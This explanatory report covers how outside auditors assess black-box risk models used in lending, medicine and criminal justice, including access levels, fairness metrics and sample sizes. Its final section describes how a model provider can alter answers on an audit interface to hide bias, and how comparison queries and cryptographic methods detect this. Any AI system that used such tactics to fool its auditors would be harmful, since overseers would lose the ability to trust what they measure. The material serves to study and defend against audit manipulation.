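# Auditing high-stakes black-box AI in healthcare, finance and criminal justice: what external auditors can access and infer

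## What an outside auditor can see and what an audit claims

Hospitals, lenders and courts use statistical models to estimate whether a patient will fall seriously ill, a borrower will repay or a defendant will offend again. These estimates inform decisions about treatment, credit and detention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that more than 60% of people in the United States live in places where such a tool informs judges' decisions on release before trial.

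The organisation that uses such a model, its deployer, often buys it from a separate developer, and either may keep its workings secret. An external auditor is anyone outside both organisations who assesses the system, such as a regulator, a hired firm, an academic, a journalist or a party to a lawsuit. Most start with little information about the system. In the Penn Engineering interview *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa observes that a company under financial audit has to hand over its data, whereas AI auditors typically work without the company's consent or cooperation.

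*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing the available evidence against a stated claim, within a stated scope (the system or components under assessment) and by stated criteria. How much evidence is available depends on which parts of the decision process the auditor can access.

### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies online for a three-year loan of $10,000. She types in her income, job and address, and the lender adds her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowers' payment histories. Errors can enter this data before any model runs. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for bank examiners, explains that if another bank has not reported her credit limit, the scoring model might use her highest past balance instead. This makes her look closer to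 her limit and can lower her score. She knows what she typed, but an outsider sees neither the form nor the file unless she or the lender shares them.

The model turns these entries into a score, which outsiders usually cannot see. Sometimes even the lender cannot see how the model produced the score. The FDIC notes that vendors may refuse to share key formulas, assumptions or code with the banks that buy their models.

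A lender turns a model's score into a decision by setting a cut-off. Each bank chooses its cut-off according to the losses it will accept, and some banks send scores in a certain range to a person for review. Two banks with the same model can therefore treat the same applicant differently. Outsiders seldom know the cut-off, though someone who could submit many invented applications might find it by seeing where approvals begin.

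A loan officer may then overrule the score. *Retail Lending*, a handbook from another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), distinguishes low-side overrides, in which the lender approves someone below the minimum score, from high-side overrides, in which it declines someone above it, for example because of a recent bankruptcy. Some lenders have dropped the human stage. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied a US online platform where software alone made both the approval and the pricing decisions. Either way, the applicant sees the result and the interest rate, but not which stage produced them.

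If a lender grants a loan, it records whether the applicant repays or defaults. If it refuses, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which the outcome is visible only for people whom the decision-maker treated one way. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that bail has the same problem, because a court can observe reoffending before trial only among the defendants whom judges release. Most outcomes can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public files from LendingClub, a US online lender, with 390,644 applications from 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications, so repayment is unknown for 86% of the applications. Even the fields that appear in both the loan file and the rejection file do not quite match. The loan amount for a funded borrower may be one that the lender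 had reduced, while the amount for a rejected applicant is the sum requested.

Lenders cannot observe how rejected applicants would have performed, so they estimate it using assumptions, a procedure known as reject inference. An auditor who works from a lender's development data may be relying on those assumptions as well as on observed outcomes.

### Kinds of access

Query access, or black-box access, is the ability to send inputs of one's choice to a system and see only its outputs. White-box access is the ability to inspect and run the model's internals, such as its weights, formula and intermediate values. Contextual access covers the material around the model: training data, code, documentation, decision logs and internal tests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call it "outside-the-box" access. (Researchers disagree over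 whether query access can ever be enough for a serious audit.)

Two further kinds of evidence concern real people. Decision records are stored scores or decisions, with or without the inputs that produced them. Outcomes are what later happened, such as illness, default or a new offence. With queries, the auditor chooses the cases and can change one entry on a form while holding the rest fixed, but can't learn from invented applicants how many real applicants resemble them. The auditor can learn this from records, but can't choose which cases they contain.

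Additional documentation or data cannot replace access to the model. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same training data can yield many different models, depending on the settings and the learning method. An auditor who has only the data can see that it contains few older patients, but cannot tell how the finished model treats them. Likewise, an auditor who has only a copy of the model cannot tell why its developers built it that way.

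"Grey-box" access has two meanings. Casper and colleagues use it for limited access to a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the access of a company that runs someone else's model and so has the logs and configuration but not the internals. A hospital that runs a vendor's alarm system has this second kind of access, and so does an auditor whom the hospital lets in.

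### Who chooses the questions, and who may publish

Labels for auditors also vary. Cen and Alur use "external" for a party hired by the audited organisation and "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the organisation has not hired. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, warn that some people would also call a hired consultant a third party. Instead of relying on the label, they advise checking who selects and pays the auditor, who sets the scope, and who controls the report.

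A firm hired by the company it audits usually gets the most help but has the least freedom. Its contract sets the scope, and the client may control publication. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, in which HireVue mediated what became public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers of general-purpose AI can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

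Journalists and academics who work from queries or public records choose their own questions and publish what they like. Academics who accept a company's files give up some of that freedom, because the company decides what to include. For example, the lender in the study by Coots and colleagues supplied every variable in its risk model but withheld the risk score. In a lawsuit, the legal claim determines the questions, and a judge may order one side to disclose material to the other while keeping it from the public.

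Regulators set their own questions within their remit and often publish their findings. Sources differ on how much regulators can see. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list them as having partial or full access to internals, whereas *AI Forensics* treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who arrives after an incident and depends on the model's holder for anything deeper. Legal powers account for much of the difference. Regulators do not always test the model even when they could. FDIC examiners, for example, leave validation to the bank and check selected parts of its work.

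### Measuring errors and gaps

In an invented example, 1,000 people in two groups of equal size apply for loans. A model scores each applicant as high risk or low risk, and the lender refuses everyone scored high risk. The example includes whether the refused applicants would have repaid their loans, which no real auditor could know.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, refused: would default | 60 | 120 | 180 |
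| High risk, refused: would repay | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Low risk, approved: default | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Low risk, approved: repay | 360 | 270 | 630 |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome, here default, whom the model flagged. In group A, the model flagged 40 of the 400 people who would repay (10%). In group B, it flagged 80 of 350 (23%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model missed, which was 40 of 100 in group A (40%) and 30 of 150 in group B (20%). Borrowers who would repay are therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused in group B as in group A, while the model misses defaulters twice as often in group A.

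Calibration holds when people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. It holds here because, in both groups, 60% of high-risk applicants and 10% of low-risk applicants would default.

The approval gap, or demographic parity gap, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B are approved, the gap is 20 percentage points. Lending audits often divide the rates instead, which here gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 (60% ÷ 80%).

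The same table can therefore be used to support both a complaint and a defence. More people in group B would default (30% against 20%), so a calibrated model flags more of them. Since 40% of the flagged people in either group would have repaid, group B has more wrongly flagged people and fewer good borrowers, which gives it a higher false positive rate. The same disagreement arose over COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica pointed to unequal false positive rates, and the developer pointed to calibration.

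AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who would default has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who would repay, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the table, the defaulter scores higher in about 60% of such pairs and ties in 35%, so AUROC is 0.78. AUROC does not measure calibration. If a software fault halved every predicted probability, the ranking would not change, so AUROC would stay the same.

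The lender cannot know whether refused applicants would have repaid, so nobody can count the 120 good borrowers among them or calculate either error rate. The approval gap can still be measured because it does not depend on outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. The default rate among approved borrowers can also be measured. It is 10% in both groups, but this gives no information about wrongful refusals. Unequal default rates would not prove much either. Coots and colleagues show that a lender with perfect risk estimates and a single cut-off would still see different default rates if risk were spread differently within each group.

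In medicine, outcome data can be misleading even when they cover every patient. A doctor who responds to an alarm may prevent the illness, and the alarm then counts as a false positive.

### Five claims an audit may make

An auditor can make a claim about how a model behaves on given inputs, how the deployed system performs on real people, whether groups fare differently, why they do, or whether someone broke the law. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to the next.

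An auditor must query a model or run a copy of it to show how it behaves on given inputs. If two applications differ only in the postcode and get different scores, that pair proves that the postcode sometimes changes the score. Casper and colleagues stress that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that it never does. Larger samples do give tighter estimates of how often it happens.

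To measure how a system performs on real people, an auditor needs records of its decisions linked to outcomes, taken from the place where the system runs. Liu and colleagues warn that developers usually build a model for a population, task or setting that differs from the buyer's, so a vendor's performance figures may not hold for the buyer.

Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many deployers do not record this. US law bars lenders of the kind that Coots and colleagues studied from asking about race, so the platform in their study estimated race from surnames and places of residence, and gender from first names. By contrast, the rules for New York City's law on audits of hiring tools forbid using inferred race or sex, according to Cen and Alur, and people who did not state theirs are left out of the comparison.

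Explaining a gap is harder than finding one. The applicants may differ in risk, or the model may misjudge one group's risk. The developer may have trained it on a poor proxy for something nobody measured, such as medical cost for illness. Loan officers may override scores unevenly. Auditors often try to find the cause by adjusting for risk factors in a regression, but Coots and colleagues identify two problems with this. Leaving out variables that the lender used can make the result overstate or understate discrimination. If the auditor includes all of them and the model does not use race, race will show no effect of its own, even where the model systematically misjudges one group. Contextual access can help, because training data and design documents let an auditor trace an error to its source.

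To claim that a system is unlawful, an auditor needs a legal test as well as statistics. In December 2025, Coots and colleagues described US lending law as prohibiting both disparate treatment, in which a lender intentionally uses a characteristic such as race, and disparate impact, in which a neutral practice produces a disparity without sufficient justification. To show disparate impact, a plaintiff has to identify the practice and a statistically significant disparity. The lender then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate need, and courts had accepted only creditworthiness as such a need. In the case of the invented lender above, the plaintiff would cite the approval gap, and the lender's obvious defence would be that its score is calibrated. Disparate treatment depends on intent, and Cen and Alur note that an auditor can learn nothing about intent from queries.

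### The formula, the vendor's model and the system in daily use

Each of the five claims must specify which system it is about, because one name can cover several. British family doctors used the QRISK2 calculator to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. In 2016 the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), reported errors in the version that the software company TPP had built into SystmOne, its patient record system. The errors came from the way codes in the record were mapped to the calculator, and they may have made some patients' scores too high and others too low. According to the medical newspaper Pulse, scores since 2009 may have been wrong where the software filled in the form from the patient's record, but a clinician who cleared the form and typed in the data got a correct score. The errors affected up to 270,000 patients, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2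 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), although the MHRA judged the overall risk low. The online calculator had no fault, so an auditor with unlimited queries to it would have found nothing wrong. An auditor who typed test patients into SystmOne by hand would also have missed the errors.

Publishing a formula does not close this gap. The Dutch probation service estimates the risk of reoffending with OxRec, a tool whose formula is public. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported three defects in the service's software version, which had produced incorrect predictions since 2018. The inspectors estimated from simulations that about 21% of cases would have fallen into a different risk category if the software had worked as intended. They did not study how much the scores had influenced probation officers' advice or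 how courts had weighed that advice, so the effect on defendants remains unknown.

Audit rules do not always specify what should be audited. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur find that its rule leaves unclear whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process around it, or some part of that process.

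## What can be estimated from queries alone

An auditor who can query a lender's model cannot test every possible application and has to work from a sample. The result therefore has a margin of error, even if the provider returns the same answers a real customer would get.

### The margin of error on an approval gap

Suppose the model approves a share p₁ of n₁ applications from men and a share p₀ of n₀ applications from women, and the auditor drew both samples at random. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

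(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Each term under the root measures the uncertainty in one group's rate, so sampling more men does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample of women.

Suppose the model approves 60% of the men and 55% of the women, a gap of 5 percentage points. With 1,000 queries per group, the margin of error is 4.3 points, so the interval runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points. With 400 per group, the margin is 6.8 points and the interval, from −1.8 to 11.8, includes zero, so a model with no gap could plausibly have produced the same result. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries.

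An interval that includes zero does not show that the gap is zero, since a gap of 11 points would also fit the smaller sample. Cen and Alur find this confusion in New York City's rules for hiring tools, which call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant". A significant result is a reason to reject the auditor's starting assumption, so if the auditor correctly assumes that a tool is fair, more data will not produce a significant confirmation. The starting assumption also affects what employers disclose, because an employer gains from releasing more data if it has to disprove a violation, but not if the auditor presumes it compliant.

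Auditors can calculate in advance how many queries they need. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas based on the gap the auditor wants to detect and the desired chance of detecting it, called power. For true rates of 60% and 55% and a power of 80%, the formula gives about 3,060 queries in total, or 1,530 per group. With 1,000 per group, the auditor would miss this gap almost four times in ten. The auditor may also tolerate a small gap and test only whether the true gap is larger. With a tolerance of two points, the total rises to about 8,500, because the test must distinguish a gap of five points from one of two points instead of from zero.

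### Small groups

A model can treat men and women alike overall and still treat older women from one ethnic minority badly. To check for this, auditors combine several attributes, which quickly makes the groups small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) used public COMPAS records with six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 groups. If an auditor spread 2,000 queries evenly over 36 groups, each would get about 56. At the same approval rates as before, a comparison between two groups would have a margin of error of 18 points. An auditor who writes the applications can add more from a rare group, but has to know what real applications from that group look like.

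Ferrara and colleagues calculated how large a group must be for a disadvantage to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a model refuses 30% of everyone, a group of ten needs at least six refusals to reach significance, or nine if the model refuses half of everyone. If it refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. A model that treated the group like everyone else would still refuse all 35 about 2.5% of the time, and it would refuse every member of a smaller group too often for that result to be significant.

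The interval formula above is unreliable for small counts, so when a group has fewer than 30 approvals or fewer than 30 refusals, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian calculation instead. It starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally plausible, then updates on the data. They compared their method with the common practice of flagging any gap above ten points. Over 20 random splits of the COMPAS data, the fixed limit flagged one small group in roughly half the splits, while their test never found enough evidence of a gap. In census data on income, the fixed limit missed a gap in a large group that their test detected.

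*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise cannot explain, measured from zero to the nearer end of the interval. For the lender above, the score would be 0.7 points with 1,000 queries per group and zero with 400. This prevents false alarms, but a model can also look fairer simply because the auditor sent it fewer queries. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma, in which estimates for very small groups become meaningless, but a standard loose enough to be measurable may be morally inadequate.

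Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. At the 5% level, an auditor who tests 36 groups should expect about two false alarms even if the model has no gaps. With a stricter threshold for each group, the auditor gets fewer false alarms but misses more real gaps.

### Rare failures

Some failures matter even at rates far below 5%, for example when a hospital's model gives a low-risk score to a patient with plainly critical readings. If the model fails on a share p of cases, the chance that n random queries show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who sees no failure in 300 random queries can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 random queries with no failure, the upper limit is about 0.1%, so a hospital network that scores a million patients a year could still have up to about 1,000 failures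 a year.

Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that no patient had in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups by age and sex. If only 60 of the 3,000 queries described women over 80, finding no failures among them would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 5% for that group. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. An auditor of a medical model has the same problem, because a wrong score is counted as a failure only if someone recognises it as wrong.

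A test of a few hundred cases that finds no failures can also be good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares pairs of possible failure rates in which one rate is half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 queries without a failure favour the lower rate by ten to one, but if they are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 such queries favour it by only 1.3 to one.

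Auditors can find rare failures faster by searching for them, for instance with extreme values or applications close to the cut-off. Each failure they find proves that the model can fail in that way. However, if 40 of 200 deliberately awkward applications produce absurd decisions, that 20% is not an estimate of how often real applicants meet the problem. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Audit Me If You Can* between auditing and red teaming, an organised search for failures that does not estimate how common they are.

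A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such a result does not imply low risk, because results vary with the team's members, instructions and number of attempts. Kaur adds that a fruitless search is informative only if the search would have succeeded more often against an unsafe model than against a safe one. If a method finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a fruitless search is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If it finds a failure in 90% of both, a fruitless search is no evidence of safety or danger.

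### The same model in different populations

An approval gap between groups depends on who applies as well as on the model. For example, if a model approves everyone who has held the same job for at least two years and refuses everyone else, its approval rate for any group is the share of that group's applicants who have held their job that long.

| Applications | Men with two years in the job | Women with two years in the job | Approval gap |
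|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Invented by the auditor | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Applicants in another city | 70% | 75% | −5 points |

Each of the three gaps is correct for its own population. An auditor who gave half the invented men and half the invented women a long job history would find no gap. Sending more queries would narrow the interval around zero, but the real applicants would still face a gap of 20 points.

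*P2NIA* (2025) says that measuring fairness requires access to the distribution of real inputs, a strong prerequisite that the usual notation leaves implicit. Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population first, such as loan applicants in the lender's area. An auditor who cannot sample that population should report the result as applying to the population they did sample. New York's rules for hiring tools allow invented applicants when there is too little historical data, but do not specify how to construct them. Cen and Alur warn that different constructions could give very different results.

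Sometimes the auditor can correct the result afterwards. In the example, if the auditor learns the real shares of men and of women who are long-serving, they can recalculate the gap from the old answers. A real credit model may use dozens of inputs, though, and the auditor would need to know how often each combination occurs among applicants.

### Changing one entry at a time

Two applications that differ in a single entry, such as the applicant's sex, form a paired query. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, any difference between the two answers must come from that entry.

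Pairs also give more precise estimates. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 applications, once as a man's and once as a woman's. The model approves 520 in both versions, 80 only as a man's and 30 only as a woman's, and refuses the other 370 both times. The approval rates are again 60% and 55%, but the margin of error on the difference falls from 4.3 points to 2.0. McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, uses only the 110 pairs in which the answers differ. Detecting small effects still takes many pairs. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tested language models, used between 766 and 2,500 pairs per attribute, and 17 of the 52 biases it reports have intervals that include zero.

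Paired queries that change only the applicant's sex miss proxies. The job-history model above either has no entry for sex or ignores it, so both versions of every application get the same answer. The test correctly shows that the model does not use sex directly. However, 80% of real men and 60% of real women get loans, and this gap comes entirely from differences in their job histories, which the test leaves out.

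The auditor could also vary job history and would find that it determines every decision. To learn whether job history stands in for sex, they would still need data on how long real men and women stay in their jobs. Changing entries one at a time can also create unrealistic applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job, and the model's outputs for them may have little bearing on real applicants. Casper and colleagues caution that many methods that explain a decision by varying the inputs do not reliably identify cause and effect.

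### Models that imitate the answers

Some auditors want to reconstruct a system's whole decision rule. They submit a large set of applications and train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict the system's answers. They then test the model on new applications. If it matches the system's answers 98% of the time, it predicts them well for applications of that kind, but it may still rely on different inputs.

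Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least $40,000. In the auditor's sample, almost everyone who earns that much lives in the north of the city, and almost everyone who earns less lives in the south. A model that imitates the lender by approving applicants with northern postcodes, ignoring income, could match 98% of its decisions. If income and postcode matched perfectly in the sample, both rules would fit every decision, and a larger sample of the same kind would not show which one the lender uses. The difference may matter in court, because a lender can defend the use of income more easily than the use of a postcode that tracks ethnicity.

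Here the auditor can settle the question with one application from a southerner who earns $50,000. With 50 inputs, there are far too many combinations to test them all, and several imitations may match every answer so far but give different results for untested applicants.

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider every rule of a given type that fits the answers so far, a set known as the version space, and find the smallest and largest approval gaps these rules would produce. If the two are close together, the auditor knows the gap without knowing which rule is correct. This works only if the real model is of the assumed type. Hartmann and colleagues applied a similar method to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model they had set to infer people's occupations from short biographies, and used a much smaller language model to imitate it. They advise treating the resulting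 bounds as a practical guide, not a guarantee, because the two models differ so much.

### Choosing each query from the previous answers

An auditor can use fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. If a lender decides on income alone, with a single cut-off somewhere below $100,000, the auditor can try $50,000 first, then $25,000 or $75,000 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten queries locate the cut-off to within about $100. An auditor who also knows the incomes of real men and women can then calculate the gap in approval rates between them without further queries.

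With random sampling, the number of queries grows with one over the square of the permitted error, so an estimate ten times as precise takes 100 times as many. Yan and Zhang point out that adaptive methods can need far fewer queries under favourable conditions when the rule adds up weighted inputs. The number then grows with the logarithm of one over the permitted error, so reducing the error from one percentage point to a tenth of a point would take only about one and a half times as many queries.

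Hartmann and colleagues measured the savings on more complex models by comparing their adaptive method with random sampling within each group. They used both methods to estimate the difference in AUROC between two groups, first for a model that flags toxic online comments, which they had built to have a large gap, and then for GPT-4.1-mini's guesses about occupations.

| Task | Permitted error in the AUROC gap | Adaptive queries | Random queries |
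|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The adaptive method saves many queries when the auditor needs a precise answer, but only a modest number otherwise. In the occupation test, it did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. The table shows when the average error over 20 runs fell to the permitted level, which the researchers could check because they knew the true gap. A real auditor runs the audit once and does not know the error. The method also needs more computing because it retrains its imitation models at every round.

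Adaptive methods depend on each answer being informative about other cases. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that no strategy beats random sampling if a model is flexible enough to fit any data. Knowing such a model's decision on one applicant may not help an auditor predict its decision on another. Their proof covers a harder task than the one in the table, because the estimate must remain correct even if the provider later switches to another model that gives the same answers to the audited queries, so it does not contradict the savings that Hartmann and colleagues found for fixed models. Adaptive queries are likely to help most when auditors know that the model has a simple form, such as a points-based credit scorecard.

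### What queries cannot reveal

To measure error rates, calibration or AUROC, the auditor has to query the model with the records of real people whose outcomes are known, because invented applicants never repay or default. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, used comments and biographies that people had already labelled. Comparing error rates also requires a larger sample than comparing approval rates, because each error rate is calculated from only some of the people. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many cases to compare true positive rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly flags) as to compare approval rates. The auditor's outcomes may also differ from the developer's, for instance if one counts a default after 60 days without payment and the other after 90.

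An auditor who can only query a system also cannot learn why it was designed as it was or test its parts separately. Casper and colleagues give the example of a filter for inputs or outputs, which an outsider cannot tell apart from the model behind it.

The auditor also cannot tell from the model's answers whether loan officers' overrides widen or narrow the gap in actual lending. To find out, the auditor needs records of the officers' decisions.

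## Checking that audited answers match real use, and what deeper access adds

An estimate from an auditor's queries describes real lending only if customers get the same answers as the auditor. A provider that knows about an audit may answer the auditor differently. Providers usually know, because regulators currently have to notify a company before auditing it, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025).

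Audited answers can also differ from real use by accident. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. Because of the faults in the Dutch probation service's OxRec software, its scores no longer matched the published formula. So an auditor who finds a mismatch still has to find out whether anyone intended it.

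### Why one interface is not enough

Suppose a lender sets up a connection for a regulator's queries, separate from the website that customers use. The regulator submits 1,000 applications and finds equal approval rates for men and women. Either the lender treats everyone equally, or the audit connection gives different answers from the website. The regulator can't tell which from these answers, and a million more queries wouldn't help, because they would only narrow the confidence interval for approval rates on the audit connection.

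Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with a single interface and no outside information cannot detect any alteration that meets the auditor's fairness threshold, however many queries the auditor makes. They illustrate this with a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model gave women the favourable prediction at 24% of the men's rate, when the auditor required at least 80%. Once the simulated provider altered answers at a rate of 32%, the auditor wrongly passed the model.

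Auditors can check whether audited answers match real use by comparing them with a second source that the provider does not control. This could be the public website or records that customers share, such as their applications and the lender's replies. A single application that the audit connection approves and the website refuses is enough to reveal a mismatch. A hospital alarm or a court's risk score has no public website, so the second source would have to be records from patients, defendants or the organisations that use the tool.

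The two sources rarely match exactly. For example, an audit connection might have a field for sex, while the public form asks only for a name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues handle this by guessing sex from the ending of the first name, which was right for 94.2% of the people in their data. Wrong guesses produce some mismatches even if the provider is honest, so the auditor calculates how many to expect and accuses the provider only if there are clearly more. In the census example, the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons with the public interface. This gave a 70% chance of detecting the alteration, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider. Queries used for comparisons are not available for measuring the gap.

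The method also requires the auditor to estimate the rate of wrong guesses from an outside source, such as a census, because a provider that supplied the estimate could make the test useless. The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor on the public website.

### Using knowledge of the task

An auditor without a second source can still check whether the answers are plausible. If the auditor has records showing which past borrowers repaid, a competent credit model should predict most of these outcomes. When the groups differ in how often they repaid, answers altered to equalise approval rates will usually fit the outcomes less well. The auditor can set a limit on the error rate, for example based on the best known models for the task, and investigate any provider that exceeds it.

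The 2025 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues shows that the auditor has to keep these records private, because a provider that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose answers that look both plausible and fair. The method also depends on a difference in repayment rates between the two groups in the records. If both groups repaid equally often, the chance of detection under the paper's formula is zero.

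The researchers tested the method on US census records of employment and on photographs of celebrities, using between 100 and 5,000 labelled cases. With no limit on errors, the simulated provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. For smile recognition, the gap it could hide shrank to zero as the auditor used more cases. Competent models rarely get smiles wrong, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. In the other three settings, the provider could still hide part of the gap even when the auditor used many cases.

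Predicting default or reoffending is probably closer to the harder tasks. The models Godinot and colleagues built for their 2026 experiments were right about 82% of the time on credit card defaults and 66% or 67% on the COMPAS records. An auditor who has to accept errors in a third of cases is unlikely to notice that a provider has altered a few per cent of its answers. Lending records also lack outcomes for people lenders refused.

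### Comparison queries

An auditor can also mix in applications for which customers have already received an answer. If the provider's answer to one of these comparison queries differs from the answer the customer received, the auditor has found a mismatch. Godinot and colleagues give the chance that at least one comparison query reveals an alteration:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Here n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of answers the provider altered, and k is the number of comparison queries. The factor q is the chance that the provider cannot tell a comparison query from the others. If the provider can never tell them apart, q is 1, and each comparison query has an m/n chance of receiving an altered answer. The chance that none of the k comparison queries receives one is (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

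Suppose an audit has 400 queries, half describing men and half women. Each altered answer changes one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two altered answers can hide a gap of one percentage point. With 20 comparison queries and q = 1, the chance of detecting two altered answers is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If the provider alters 40 answers, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

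| Answers altered (of 400) | Largest gap this can hide | Detection with 5 comparison queries | With 20 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 10 | 5 points | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| 40 | 20 points | 41% | 88% | 99% |

Comparison queries are therefore good at exposing a large hidden gap but poor at exposing a small one. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of two altered answers, the auditor would need to know the true answers to more than three-quarters of the 400 applications. Detection also becomes less likely if the provider can recognise the comparison queries. If q falls to 0.8, the chance of catching at least one of 40 altered answers with 20 comparison queries drops from 88% to 81%.

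The formula counts any difference as a detection, so the known answers have to be exact and current. If the lender updated its model after a customer applied, it could answer the auditor honestly and still not match the record. The researchers suggest crowdsourcing to label comparison queries, but this seems risky, because the crowd's labels can differ from the answers of the model actually in use.

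### Hiding which queries count

In the same paper, Godinot and colleagues propose a way to stop a provider from tailoring its answers to the audit. The provider and the auditor first agree on a long list of applications. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, using a cryptographic method that exposes any later change. The auditor then looks up the answers to a random part of the list through private information retrieval, a technique for fetching database entries without revealing to the provider which ones. The auditor sees only the answers it looks up. Each lookup takes about 0.12 seconds for a one-gigabyte table of answers.

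In the detection formula, n then becomes the length of the whole list. Suppose the list has 2,000 applications, again half from men and half from women, and the auditor looks up 400. To hide a gap of five points across the list, the provider has to alter 50 answers instead of 10. However, 50 of 2,000 is the same share as 10 of 400, so a comparison query is no more likely to hit an altered answer than before. Detection improves because the gap in a random sample varies and the provider can't be sure what the auditor's sample will show. To pass reliably, it has to reduce the gap across the list to well below the auditor's limit, which takes more alterations.

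The researchers calculated the effect for seven combinations of dataset and group, with a provider that wanted to hide half of its gap. The chance of detection roughly doubled in most cases. With 50 comparison queries, it rose from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data and from 20% to 36% for sex in the credit card data. The doubling comes largely from this set-up, because the provider facing hidden queries had to erase its whole gap, which takes about twice as many alterations as erasing half. For a hate speech detection model, where the smaller language group made up only 8% of the list, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

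The provider still knows the full list and can alter its answer to any case on it. If those cases do not resemble real applicants, passing the audit may be only weak evidence of how the provider treats real applicants.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince an auditor that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model. The statement could be, for example, that the approval gap on a given dataset is below a limit. Researchers have designed such proofs for the training of decision trees, for audits of a secret model on secret data, and for decisions made after deployment. Godinot and colleagues note that the provider has to take an active part in the procedure, which may also need a lot of computing. A proof about one model also doesn't show that customers get their decisions from that model, unless it covers those decisions too.

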